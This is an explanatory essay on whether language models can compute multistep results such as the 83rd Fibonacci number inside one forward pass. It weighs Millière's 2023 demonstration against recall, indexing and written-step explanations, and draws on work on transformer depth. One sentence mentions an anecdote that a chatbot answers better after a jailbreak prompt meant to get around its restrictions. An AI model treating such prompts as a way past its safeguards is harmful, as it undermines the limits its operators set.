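# Multistep calculation inside a language model without tools: the Fibonacci demonstration and the evidence on implicit reasoning

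## How a language model produces an answer, and where calculation can happen

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues text. People use these models to do arithmetic, trace programs and solve other problems that take several steps. When a model writes out its steps, readers can see where the calculation happened. When it writes only a correct result, the calculation is harder to locate, because the model may have done it internally or may have memorized the result during training. In March 2023, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave a GPT model a program that computes the 83rd Fibonacci number. The model returned the right number although it had no tool for running code, but it failed when he asked for the number directly. Judging the possible explanations requires a rough understanding of what happens between a prompt and its answer.

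### One prompt, followed to its answer

Suppose a user types `a = 3; b = a + 4; print(b)` and asks what the program prints. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Here the tokens are roughly `a`, `=`, `3`, `;`, `b` and so on. The model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each run of the text through the network, ending in one next token, is called a forward pass. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from this loop that a network first trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Learning to add is one way to get better at predicting what follows "3 + 4 =".

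At the start of a pass, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The transformer, the usual design, then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from the residual streams of earlier positions into the current one, and a small network called the MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and in large models the vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers, so one position can hold several facts at once.

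The model could work out the little program's answer in four layers. In the first, a head at the position of `3` copies in the name `a`, so the stream there holds "3, the value of a". In the second, a head at the second `a` finds the position with that label and copies the 3 across. In the third, a head at `4` copies the 3 from the second `a`, the MLP turns "3 plus 4" into 7, and the stream there also picks up the label `b`. In the fourth, a head at the last position in the prompt can then look for the value of `b` and copy the 7. The remaining layers add little. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and `7` scores highest.

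Training sets a model's weights, and nobody programs this layout into them, so a given model may reach 7 quite differently, for instance because "3", "4" and a plus sign close together were usually enough to predict it during training. However, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs made only of assignments and found attention heads that pass values from variable to variable in much this way. They identified these heads by patching, which means replacing an internal activation with the one from another input.

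### Why the layers limit the steps

The example needed four layers because each operation depended on the result of the one before it. An operation that depends on an earlier result in this way is a sequential step. Operations that do not depend on one another need no extra layers. If the program had also contained `c = 5; d = c + 1`, the same layers could have calculated `d` at other positions at the same time.

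An attention head in layer 4 can copy from any earlier position, but only what that position held after layer 3, not what layer 4 or any later layer adds there. Information therefore moves up one layer each time a head reads it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can travel at most L steps in one forward pass of a transformer with L layers. A longer prompt allows more calculation in parallel but doesn't increase the number of steps that can happen in sequence.

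If the top layer produces an intermediate value that still needs work, the model can return it to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token, which the next pass takes as input. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) bases its measure on the fact that written tokens are a transformer's only route from later layers to earlier ones. Each written token allows another full pass through the layers. In theory, the gain is large. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of constant depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T logic gates can solve.

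How deep is one pass, then? Layers are a slightly crude unit, because a layer does several things in a row. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations on pairs of numbers instead, and take the longest chain of them that passes through no written token. For a standard transformer they arrive at roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

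where L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual-stream vector and S the number of tokens in the text; the half-brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers would have a depth of 8,300 on a text of about a thousand tokens and 9,300 on a text of about a million. The text grows a thousandfold and the depth by 12 per cent. Adding layers is what counts.

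The figure of 9,300 is an upper limit, and probably a very loose one, on the number of program steps such a model could carry out internally. Most of the 9,300 operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, and the model may need a whole layer, or several, to produce one useful sum.

He and colleagues ran a more direct test. They gave small transformers a list of rearrangements of a few objects and asked for the net effect of doing them all in order. Transformers that wrote down the running result after each item solved lists of every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased those written results before the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Transformers trained to answer without writing anything in between solved only short lists, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. This is good evidence that depth limits transformers in practice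 as well as in theory. The test doesn't show at what length a large commercial model would fail. The hardest versions of the task also come from a family for which theory rules out any shallow procedure that beats guessing on long lists, and an ordinary program may not require as much depth.

Some newer designs raise the limit on depth. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose 22 layers run twice, for a total of 44. Depth depends on how many layers a pass applies, whether or not they are distinct. According to press reports in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses some looping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its chief scientist said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A more radical design feeds whole vectors,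 instead of tokens, back to the bottom layer. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the hidden depth then multiplies with every round.

### The Fibonacci loop

The Fibonacci sequence is a convenient test of all this because its rule is tiny and each term depends on earlier ones. It starts with 0 and 1, and every later term is the sum of the two before it:

F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2).

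That gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on, with F(10) = 55. A common way to compute a term in the programming language Python is a loop that keeps only the latest two values:

```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a

print(fib(10))
```

The variables start as the pair (0, 1). Each round moves the second value into first place and puts the sum of both in second place, so the pair becomes (1, 1), then (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5). After n rounds the first value is F(n). Each round uses the result of the previous one, so the rounds must run in sequence, and the loop as written takes 83 of them to reach the 83rd number. The program with `a` and `b` above lists every operation, whereas in this one a single number sets how many rounds run. Changing that number from 10 to 83 barely alters the prompt but makes the calculation about eight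 times as long.

### Four ways to a correct number

If a model answers `fib(10)` with 55, it may be recalling the number. The beginning of the Fibonacci sequence appears all over the internet, and training can store such a list in the weights, where a prompt can trigger its recall. Millière and Buckner note that models store some training text word for word, though their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that isn't in the training data. When a model recalls a number, an observer sees the number immediately after the question.

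In implicit reasoning, the layers calculate the result, and the intermediate values exist only as patterns in the residual stream. The calculation may follow the program line by line, or it may take a shortcut that reaches the result in fewer sequential steps. The observer again sees the question followed immediately by the number.

Recalling an answer and calculating it look the same from outside. Both produce the same output tokens, and in a standard transformer both take the same time, because every pass runs through every layer. A model could also combine the two, for example by recalling F(8) and F(9) and adding them. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence of how the model got it. To address this sort of ambiguity, Millière and Buckner recommend posing problems whose answers are unlikely to be in the training data, or examining the model's internal activations and intervening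 on them.

A chain of thought is easier to spot because the model writes intermediate steps before the answer ("1, 1, 2, 3, 5 ..."), although the chat window may hide them. Each written value becomes input to the next pass. It is less certain that the visible steps produce the answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. A proof by He and colleagues shows that on tasks that need more sequential steps than one pass allows, a model without the content of its chain can do no better than a shallow calculation could. The two findings are compatible, because the chain may not contribute to the answer on a task that a single pass can manage. On a long serial task the model needs the chain, though nothing in the proof requires that a human could follow it.

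Finally, the model can call an external tool. It writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the result is added to the model's input as text. The arithmetic then happens outside the network, and the model only has to copy the number. The call and its result appear in the log, but someone who sees only the final reply may not know that the model used a tool.

Many chatbots of 2025 and 2026 take one of these last two routes without being told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes models that generate separate "reasoning tokens" before they answer and between tool calls. A correct Fibonacci number from such a system is not evidence of implicit reasoning. To test for that, the experimenter has to switch off both the written reasoning and the tools, which are controlled separately. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, GPT-5.1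 has a setting of "none", at which it does no reasoning before it answers but can still call tools.

Not every model has the first switch. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's faster models, accepts "none", according to OpenAI's model guide, while the larger GPT-6.1 Sol goes no lower than "low". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists settings from "low" to "max" for that model. Telling such a model in the prompt to answer at once is a weaker control, because the instruction may shorten the visible reply without removing the reasoning tokens.

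## The 2023 demonstration with the 83rd Fibonacci number

Millière gave his demonstration at a conference on the philosophy of deep learning, held at New York University from 24 to 26 March 2023. He organized the conference with the philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers, according to its website, New York University's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* (2023). The main published account of the demonstration is the journalist George Musser's article in Scientific American, *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*.

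### What Musser reported

Musser's article is about why models trained to continue text can do things that nobody trained them to do. On one view, which he associates with the linguist Emily Bender, a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that regurgitates what it has learned. GPT's ability to write computer programs is weak evidence against that view, because the internet is full of programs to imitate. Running a program seemed to be stronger evidence, because the output depends on what every line does, and a model can't produce it just by imitating how code looks.

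Millière called GPT's correct answer to his Fibonacci program "multistep reasoning of a very high degree". GPT failed when asked the question directly, and Musser takes this contrast to suggest that it was doing its own calculations when it answered the program, not repeating something from the internet.

Musser reports that Millière's demonstration did not use the plug-in, which OpenAI introduced later, that lets ChatGPT run code. This clarification is useful because OpenAI showed a demo of its code tool that same March, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and developers had already begun to connect GPT to Python interpreters with their own software. Musser also treats the plug-in as a tacit admission that GPT alone should not be able to run code. That is a lot to infer from a product decision, since a tool that makes no arithmetic errors is useful even to a model that can often calculate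 correctly without one.

If GPT did run the program, it needed somewhere to store the values of `a` and `b`. A conventional computer keeps each variable in its own memory location and overwrites the value on every pass through the loop. A language model has no such working memory. Millière hypothesized that GPT had improvised one from its mechanisms for interpreting words in context, much as nature repurposes existing capacities.

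Those mechanisms are mainly the attention heads, which help a model track who does the biting in a sentence such as "man bites dog". In Preposterous Universe's *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Millière compared them to a content-addressable memory, in which items are found by their content rather than by a numbered location. He said attention modules can read and write different kinds of information in separate parts of the vector space. On his hypothesis, a mechanism that can find the subject of a verb might also find the current value of `a`.

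Millière had proposed this idea nine months before he applied it to the Fibonacci result. In *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), he suggested that transformers achieve a "soft" form of variable binding (attaching a value to a name) by routing information through parts of the layers that act as memory. In his abstract in the conference booklet, *The Philosophy of Deep Learning*, he calls this "fuzzy variable binding" and contrasts it with the strict binding of classical symbolic systems. Wu and colleagues later tested a related idea on a small transformer.

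But this is a hypothesis about how a model could hold values, and it would apply just as well, and probably more easily, if GPT wrote the intermediate values into its reply and looked them up there. The loop mentions `a` and `b` only a few times, while their values change over 83 rounds. Unless the model writes those values out, most of them have no token of their own for an attention head to find.

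Musser adds that other researchers have since confirmed the ability and found that it fails when the calculations are too complex. He doesn't name them or say how complex a calculation must be for it to fail. The sentence may be a later addition, because the article has changed since it first appeared. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, gives Millière's affiliation as Columbia University, where he worked in 2023, and the current version gives it as Macquarie University in Australia.

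### What the account leaves out

Musser was writing for a general readership and left out several important details. He doesn't say which GPT model Millière used. GPT-4 came out that same month, and many people were still using GPT-3.5. He also doesn't give the program or the rest of the prompt. Millière may have asked GPT to "run this code" or to reply with only the output, and those requests would probably get very different answers.

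Without a transcript, it is also unclear whether GPT wrote intermediate values before its answer. Musser comes close to settling this when he later discusses prompts that ask for a chain of thought and remarks that GPT found the Fibonacci number without such coaching. But his remark describes only Millière's prompt. Chatbots often write out steps without being asked, so GPT could have listed "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 ..." before its answer without contradicting Musser.

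Nor does he say how many times Millière tried each prompt. Chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a right answer on one occasion and a wrong one on the next. Suppose GPT had the same probability p of success on both prompts. With one try each, the chance that it would get the program right and the question wrong is

p × (1 − p),

which is one in four when p is 0.5. A single pair of attempts could therefore show a gap where none exists. Ten successes out of ten with the program and none out of ten with the question would be another matter. The chance of that, again with p at 0.5, is about one in a million.

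A wrong answer from GPT would also be informative. The correct output of the loop is 99194853094755497. If GPT answered the direct question with 61305790721611591, the preceding Fibonacci number, it may only have counted differently. An answer of 99194853094755490 would suggest recall, because an ordinary loop in JavaScript, whose standard numbers are exact only to about 16 digits, prints this value, and such output has probably ended up on web pages. A number of the right length that started correctly but had wrong later digits could be half-remembered or the result of an approximate calculation. A correct last digit would mean little, because the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers repeat every 60 terms, as a University of Surrey page on number patterns explains. The 83rd therefore ends in the same digit as the 23rd, which is only 28657.

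Some of these details may be on video. Millière gave a lecture titled "Compositionality in Deep Neural Networks" at the conference on 26 March, and the conference website links to recordings of the talks. Musser doesn't say whether the demonstration was part of that lecture, and the abstract in the booklet doesn't mention Fibonacci numbers or running code.

Musser's article also describes a case with much firmer evidence. Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a small copy of GPT on lists of Othello moves. They used a second network to find where the model represented the board. When they changed a black piece to white in that representation, the model's moves changed to match. Musser reports no such intervention on the GPT in Millière's demonstration. OpenAI had not released that model's weights, so outsiders could judge it only by its replies.

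### From a failed question to a running program

The argument that GPT carried out the program has more steps than Musser's short account makes explicit. In full, it would go roughly as follows:

1. When Millière supplied the program, GPT returned the right number.
2. When he asked directly, GPT returned a wrong number.
3. If training had stored the number in GPT's weights, the direct question would have brought it out.
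4. So training had not stored the number.
5. GPT had no tool, so if it had not stored the number, it must have calculated it.
6. To calculate the number from a program is to carry out the program.
7. So GPT carried out the program.

Musser at first writes only that the failed question "suggests" this. Two paragraphs later he writes more confidently that the ability "demonstrates" that language models develop an internal complexity well beyond shallow statistics.

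The sixth step does not follow, because a model that recognizes the loop as the Fibonacci loop can get its output in other ways, such as by recalling two neighbouring terms and adding them. It would then have calculated something without running the program. If GPT wrote out the terms one by one, it may well have followed the program, but in its reply rather than inside the network.

The third step is the weakest, because the failed question shows only that this wording did not trigger recall on this occasion. The number may still have been in the weights, and a different prompt could have retrieved it. Musser himself reports two observations that support this possibility. He notes that a slight change in the wording of a problem can leave a model unable to solve it. He also quotes William Hahn of Florida Atlantic University, who finds that a chatbot answers scientific questions better after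 a "jailbreak" prompt, meant to get around the system's restrictions, than when asked directly. These are only anecdotes, but they make it hard to assume that a model will produce whatever it has stored when asked.

GPT's failure on the direct question is also hard to explain if it could calculate internally. It could write a Fibonacci program on request, so in some sense it had the rule, yet it didn't carry out 83 rounds of that rule when Millière asked for the 83rd number. Perhaps only the program triggers the calculation, because it spells out the procedure and the question doesn't. That seems plausible to a point, but it means that GPT had an ability that one wording triggered and another did not. Anyone who accepts this for calculation can hardly rule it out for recall.

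### Stored facts that one wording reaches and another doesn't

Better evidence that recall depends on wording came six months after the conference, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their main test, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, used fictitious celebrities. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have learned the pairs in its earlier training. The training sentences gave the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others.

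The researchers then fine-tuned a model on these sentences, meaning they trained it further on them, and prompted it in the opposite order. The correct completion was no more likely than random words. So a model can learn to name the film when given Daphne Barrington's name but fail to name her when given the film. Someone who tested only the second direction would wrongly conclude that the fact had not been in its training data.

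Later work suggests that the reversal curse comes at least partly from the way people train these models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, Meta's language model, with GLM, which has a different training objective. On a reversed task of this kind, GLM got about 80 per cent of the answers right and Llama got none. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things appear in text very often and most appear rarely, so many facts may never appear in both orders. They trained the model on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and the like intact, and this helped considerably on the reversed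 tasks.

The GPT of March 2023 was trained to predict the next token, as Llama was, so the reversal curse probably applied to it. But the comparison with the Fibonacci case is fairly loose. Berglund and colleagues reversed the order of a fact, whereas both of Millière's prompts led from the position, 83, to the number. The curse makes it unsafe to infer that a model hasn't stored a fact because it fails to answer a question about it. It gives no reason to think a program would be a better cue than a question for this number.

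Some web pages print Fibonacci numbers right beside programs that compute them. Rosetta Code's *Fibonacci sequence*, for instance, has programs in many programming languages, and a comment next to one in assembly language gives the 13th number as 233 and the 24th as 46368. Lists that reach the 83rd number are not unusual either, because the 64-bit integers that many programs use can hold every term up to the 92nd. A model trained on enough such pages could learn that a program of this shape is followed by numbers from this list, whereas a question in ordinary English may more often be followed by an explanation of the sequence.

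All this is conjecture, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of how it trained GPT-4, and outsiders can't check whether the training data included a program followed by 99194853094755497. But the conjecture is modest, and the third step of the argument holds only if the conjecture is false.

### Which number is the 83rd?

The direct question has another defect, which is that it has more than one defensible answer. According to *Fibonacci sequence*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, the sequence commonly starts from 0 and 1, but some authors start it from 1 and 1, and Fibonacci himself started from 1 and 2. If the first number in the list counts as number one, the choice changes the result:

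| The list starts | 10th number | 83rd number |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 34 | 61305790721611591 |
| 1, 1 | 55 | 99194853094755497 |
| 1, 2 | 89 | 160500643816367088 |

Mathematicians can avoid the problem by numbering the 0 as position zero. MathWorld's *Fibonacci Number* sets F(1) and F(2) to 1 and adds F(0) = 0 by convention. On that numbering, F(83) is 99194853094755497, whether or not the list starts with 0. But a person asked for "the 83rd Fibonacci number" who writes down 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and counts to the 83rd entry will get F(82).

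A program specifies how the Fibonacci numbers are counted, so it settles which answer is correct. The usual loop, run for 83 rounds, returns F(83), while a program that prints 83 terms beginning with 0 would end with 61305790721611591. Millière's two prompts therefore differed in more than whether they included a procedure. A fairer direct question would have stated that the first two Fibonacci numbers are both 1.

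For a difference in indexing to explain the whole gap, GPT's "wrong" answer would have to be one of the other numbers in the table, without anyone noticing. This is possible, because the two 17-digit numbers look nothing alike, and a person who compares a reply with one expected value sees only that they differ. But chatbots of that period could produce long numbers that are wrong under any convention, and a simple error seems more likely. Indexing would also explain only why the question failed, not how GPT produced 17 correct digits when it had the program.

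### Six explanations and what each predicts

At least six explanations are compatible with what Musser reported. They imply different things about the details he left out and the results of further tests. One test is to change the program so that its output is no longer a famous number. For example, it could calculate a term of the Padovan sequence, which has a rule about as short as Fibonacci's, but each term is the sum of the terms two and three places back.

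| Explanation | Why the program worked and the question didn't | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal execution | The program set off a round-by-round calculation in the layers | The reply contains no steps. Altered programs of the same length work about as well. Accuracy falls as the number of rounds grows. |
| Recall cued by the code | The code was a better cue for a stored number than the question was | The reply contains no steps. Altered programs fail, and the model may answer with a Fibonacci number anyway. Some other wording of the question works. |
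| Resolved indexing | GPT counted from a different start when it had no code to go by | The wrong answer was 61305790721611591 or 160500643816367088. The question works once it fixes the start. |
| Shortcut | The program led GPT to a formula, or to stored terms that it could add | The reply contains no steps. Accuracy depends less on the number of rounds. Altered programs fail if the model has no shortcut for them. |
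| Written steps | GPT listed the terms for the program and answered the question at once | The transcript contains earlier terms. The program fails if the user demands the number alone. The question works if the user asks for every term. |
| Chance | GPT was unreliable on both prompts and happened to get one of them right | Repeated attempts give similar success rates on both prompts. |

Chance here means that GPT had some way of getting the number that worked only part of the time, and that the luck of two attempts made the prompts look different. GPT couldn't have guessed the digits blindly, because there are 90 quadrillion 17-digit numbers. Several explanations can hold at once. For instance, GPT might have recalled a Fibonacci number in both cases and picked the neighbouring one when it had no code to fix the count.

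The test with an altered program follows a principle that Millière defended a few months later in Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023). Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, had given GPT models the kind of short stories psychologists use to test whether children can keep track of what other people know. The models did well, and he concluded that they had acquired this ability. When another researcher changed the stories in ways that would hardly bother a human reader, the models' performance collapsed. Millière took this as good evidence that the models lacked the competence their scores had suggested. By the same reasoning, a model that gives the correct answer for a sequence as well known in programming as Fibonacci's may still fail on programs it has never seen.

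Until someone runs such tests, the choice between internal execution and cued recall depends on how likely each was to produce a correct answer in the first place. Some invented figures show how this works. Leave written steps aside, and suppose it was an even bet that training had stored the number. If it had, say the direct question would still fail 30 per cent of the time, and in those cases the program would bring the number out half the time. The probability of Millière's result is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If training had not stored the number, the direct question was almost certain to fail, and the probability of his result is simply the probability c that GPT could calculate the program's output internally. So

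odds of recall against calculation = 0.15 : c.

The probability that the model calculated the answer is about 77 per cent if c is 0.5. If c is 0.05, recall is three times as likely as calculation, even though the model failed to answer the direct question correctly. The conclusion therefore depends on c, and 83 additions in a row, on numbers that grow to 17 digits, are a lot to expect from a model that writes nothing down.

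## How many steps the 83rd Fibonacci number takes

How much to expect of GPT depends on the method it would have used to calculate the 83rd Fibonacci number. Other methods take far fewer steps than the loop, though each step is harder.

### Eighty-two additions in a row

After 82 rounds of the loop, `b` already holds F(83). The last round only moves it into `a` and calculates F(84), which the program never uses. So the loop needs 82 additions in order. The early ones are trivial, but from F(45) on every sum has at least ten digits, and the last useful addition is

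37889062373143906 + 61305790721611591 = 99194853094755497.

If each of GPT-3's 96 layers could do one addition, the loop would fit, leaving 14 layers for reading the prompt and producing the answer. OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. Sheffield and colleagues found that serial depth has grown slowly across open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), so it would be a little surprising if GPT-4 had several times as many layers as GPT-3.

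However, one exact 17-digit addition is probably too much for one layer. Transformers usually calculate with 16- or 32-bit numbers and F(83) needs 57 bits, so the model has to spread each term over several entries of the residual stream, perhaps one per digit. The digits in all the columns are easy to add in parallel, but a carry from one column changes the next. In the sum above, 9 + 5 in the hundreds column makes 14, which adds 1 to the thousands column. In 4999 + 1, the carry runs through every column, so the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. A network can work out all the carries at once, but this takes further operations after adding the columns. With 96 layers, the model can reach F(49) if each addition takes two layers, or F(33) if it takes three.

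A computer stores the instruction `a, b = b, a + b` once and runs it 83 times. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so training would also have to build a separate adder for each round and connect it to the next. Learning to predict ordinary text seems unlikely to produce that. The chance c that GPT could calculate the output internally by running the loop as written therefore looks close to zero.

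Counting elementary operations seems to allow more steps, but bounds of this kind are very loose. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the serial depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a Google model, at no more than 21,235 operations on a text of 256,000 tokens. That is at most about 259 operations for each of the 82 additions.

### Six doublings

Two rounds of the loop turn the pair (a, b) into (a + b, a + 2b), and a single step could do this directly. The same is true of any number of rounds k:

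(a, b) → (F(k − 1) × a + F(k) × b, F(k) × a + F(k + 1) × b).

If the pair already holds F(k) and F(k + 1), this step takes it to position 2k. With F(k − 1) rewritten as F(k + 1) − F(k), the result is

F(2k) = F(k) × (2F(k + 1) − F(k))

F(2k + 1) = F(k)² + F(k + 1)².

Adding the two gives F(2k + 2), which the route needs whenever it lands on an odd position. To plan the route to 83, halve the number repeatedly, rounding down, until you get to 1. Then work upwards:

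| k | F(k) | F(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 55 | 89 |
| 20 | 6765 | 10946 |
| 41 | 165580141 | 267914296 |
| 83 | 99194853094755497 | not needed |

The last row comes from 165580141² + 267914296², which is 27416783093579881 + 71778070001175616.

The doubling route takes about 14 operations in sequence instead of 82. A model that had memorized F(20) and F(21), which are short and appear on many web pages, would need only about five. If the number of steps were the only constraint, the doubling route would fit easily into 96 layers.

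The multiplications are the hard part, because squaring a nine-digit number by the school method means multiplying 81 pairs of digits and adding the products in 17 columns, with carries. The last doubling needs two such squares, and a single wrong digit in either makes the answer wrong. GPT would also have had to use this method even though the program describes a different one. The doubling formulas are well known among programmers and GPT had probably seen them in training, but that does not mean it had layers that could carry them out on nine-digit numbers. Here c may be a bit higher than for the loop, but it is probably still small.

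### Cheap digits and expensive ones

Some digits of F(83) need hardly any of this work. F(n) is the nearest whole number to φⁿ/√5, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. In logarithms to base 10, that gives

log F(83) ≈ 83 × 0.20899 − 0.34949 = 16.99668,

so F(83) is about 9.92 × 10¹⁶, a 17-digit number that begins with 99. Five decimal places are enough for this estimate. To get all 17 digits from the formula, a model would need φ and its 83rd power to at least 17 significant digits, which is no easier than exact arithmetic on whole numbers.

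Finding the last digit takes even fewer steps. Last digits repeat every 60 terms, so F(83) ends in 7, as F(23) does. The last two digits repeat only every 300 terms, so they can't be looked up from an earlier term in this way, but they can be found by doubling, which gives F(83) as the sum of the squares of F(41) and F(42). The last two digits of a square depend only on the last two digits of the number squared. F(41) ends in 41 and F(42) in 96, so their squares end in 81 and 16, and F(83) ends in 97.

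The middle digits are harder to calculate than the first and last ones. When a model squares a nine-digit number, the units column contains one product of two digits, while the ninth column contains nine products and the carries from all the columns below. So if a reply began with 9919 and ended in 97 but was wrong in between, the model would probably have estimated the size of the number and worked out its ending separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, combines two such methods even when it adds two-digit numbers.

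But a single slip in the loop can look rather similar. Suppose a model drops a carry, makes F(40) 10 too small and does everything else correctly. The error grows by the Fibonacci rule, so F(41) is also 10 too small, F(42) is 20 too small, F(43) 30 and F(44) 50. By the 83rd term the error has reached 10 × F(44), and the answer is 99194846080668167, which still has the first six digits and the last one right.

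The difference between this answer and the correct one can tell the two cases apart. It is 7014087330, which is ten times a Fibonacci number. Fewer than 3,000 possible differences have this form (plus or minus a power of ten times a Fibonacci number), so a match in a 17-digit answer is unlikely to be a coincidence. A match would be good evidence that the model followed the loop and made one error, but it wouldn't show whether the model did so in its layers or in written steps. After several errors, the difference would be harder to recognize.

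### What the tokens of the answer add

A 17-digit answer usually takes more than one forward pass. If tokens hold up to three digits, the model writes the answer as 991, 948, 530, 947, 554 and 97, using one pass per token. Six passes through 96 layers make 576 layers in total, which may seem like plenty of room for the loop.

Only the written token goes from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. After two passes the text contains 991948, the beginning of F(83), but not F(41) or any other intermediate value that the calculation still needs. Later passes can read values from earlier positions, but a value computed in one layer can be read only in higher layers, so this adds no depth. A longer answer also doesn't increase the hidden depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure.

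The extra passes help a little, because each has to produce only three digits and adds a position where the model can do more work in parallel. But carries move from right to left and the model writes from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into 530 before it writes 947.

In an earlier experiment, a model wrote a row of dots before its answer. The row had as many tokens as the problem was thought to need, but the model did no better than when it answered immediately. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* offers the explanation that extra tokens add useful depth only if they carry a result that a later step can use.

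Writing out the sequence does this. The terms from F(1) to F(83) have 741 digits, or 276 tokens of up to three digits, plus the commas. Each pass then has to work out at most a few digits of one sum, whose two terms are already in the text. This is so much easier than any of the internal routes that, if a model were free to write out steps, the natural first guess would be that it had done so.

### What theory rules out

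Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of a fixed depth can solve any problem a standard transformer can solve in one pass, if the circuits' gates can check whether the number of active inputs exceeds a threshold. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, no transformer can solve, for example, every system of linear equations exactly in one pass.

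Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their negative results hold only for large enough inputs, and that their proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. F(83) is a single number that a transformer could store, so no theorem of this kind can show that a transformer is unable to produce it.

Nor does the limit rule out Fibonacci numbers in general. Consider this fraction:

1/998999 = 0.000 001 001 002 003 005 008 013 021 034 055 …

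The decimals list the Fibonacci numbers in blocks of three digits until the numbers become too long for their blocks. With blocks of 18 digits, the fraction 1/(10³⁶ − 10¹⁸ − 1) has F(83) in its 84th block. One division is therefore enough to produce F(83), and exact division belongs to TC⁰. This division runs to about 1,500 digits, and nobody would expect a language model to do it, but in principle F(83) doesn't require the 82 sequential steps that the loop takes.

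The Fibonacci rule allows this because it only adds, so any number of rounds can merge into one step of the same simple form. Not every repeated rule allows it. In iterated squaring, each round squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no method is much faster than going round by round for suitable p. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* describes a test with p below 1,000, where the assumption doesn't strictly apply. The task was still hard for small transformers to learn without written steps, but one layer was enough when the transformer wrote down every intermediate result.

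Many programs also apply different operations at different steps, depending on their input. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied a simple version of this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*: the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another with each input symbol. They proved that a transformer can follow any finite automaton through T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer merges neighbouring moves into pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on, much like the doubling route. For a large class of automata, which they call solvable, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with T.

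The last digit of the Fibonacci loop belongs to this solvable class. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and every round applies the same update, so the automaton moves around a cycle. The theorem doesn't cover the full value of F(n), because an automaton with a fixed number of states can't hold ever larger numbers. It also doesn't cover the shuffling of five objects, for which a fixed number of layers isn't enough for long lists unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

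A weighted automaton fits the full sequence better. It keeps a short list of numbers, such as two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, and updates them by multiplying and adding. In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024), transformers learned to imitate more than half of the tested automata over 64 steps, with a mean squared error below 0.001. In theory, six layers should be enough, but the number needed in practice sometimes differed, and for some automata even the deepest models were not accurate enough. An approximation like this might give the leading digits of F(83), but the program's output has to be exact.

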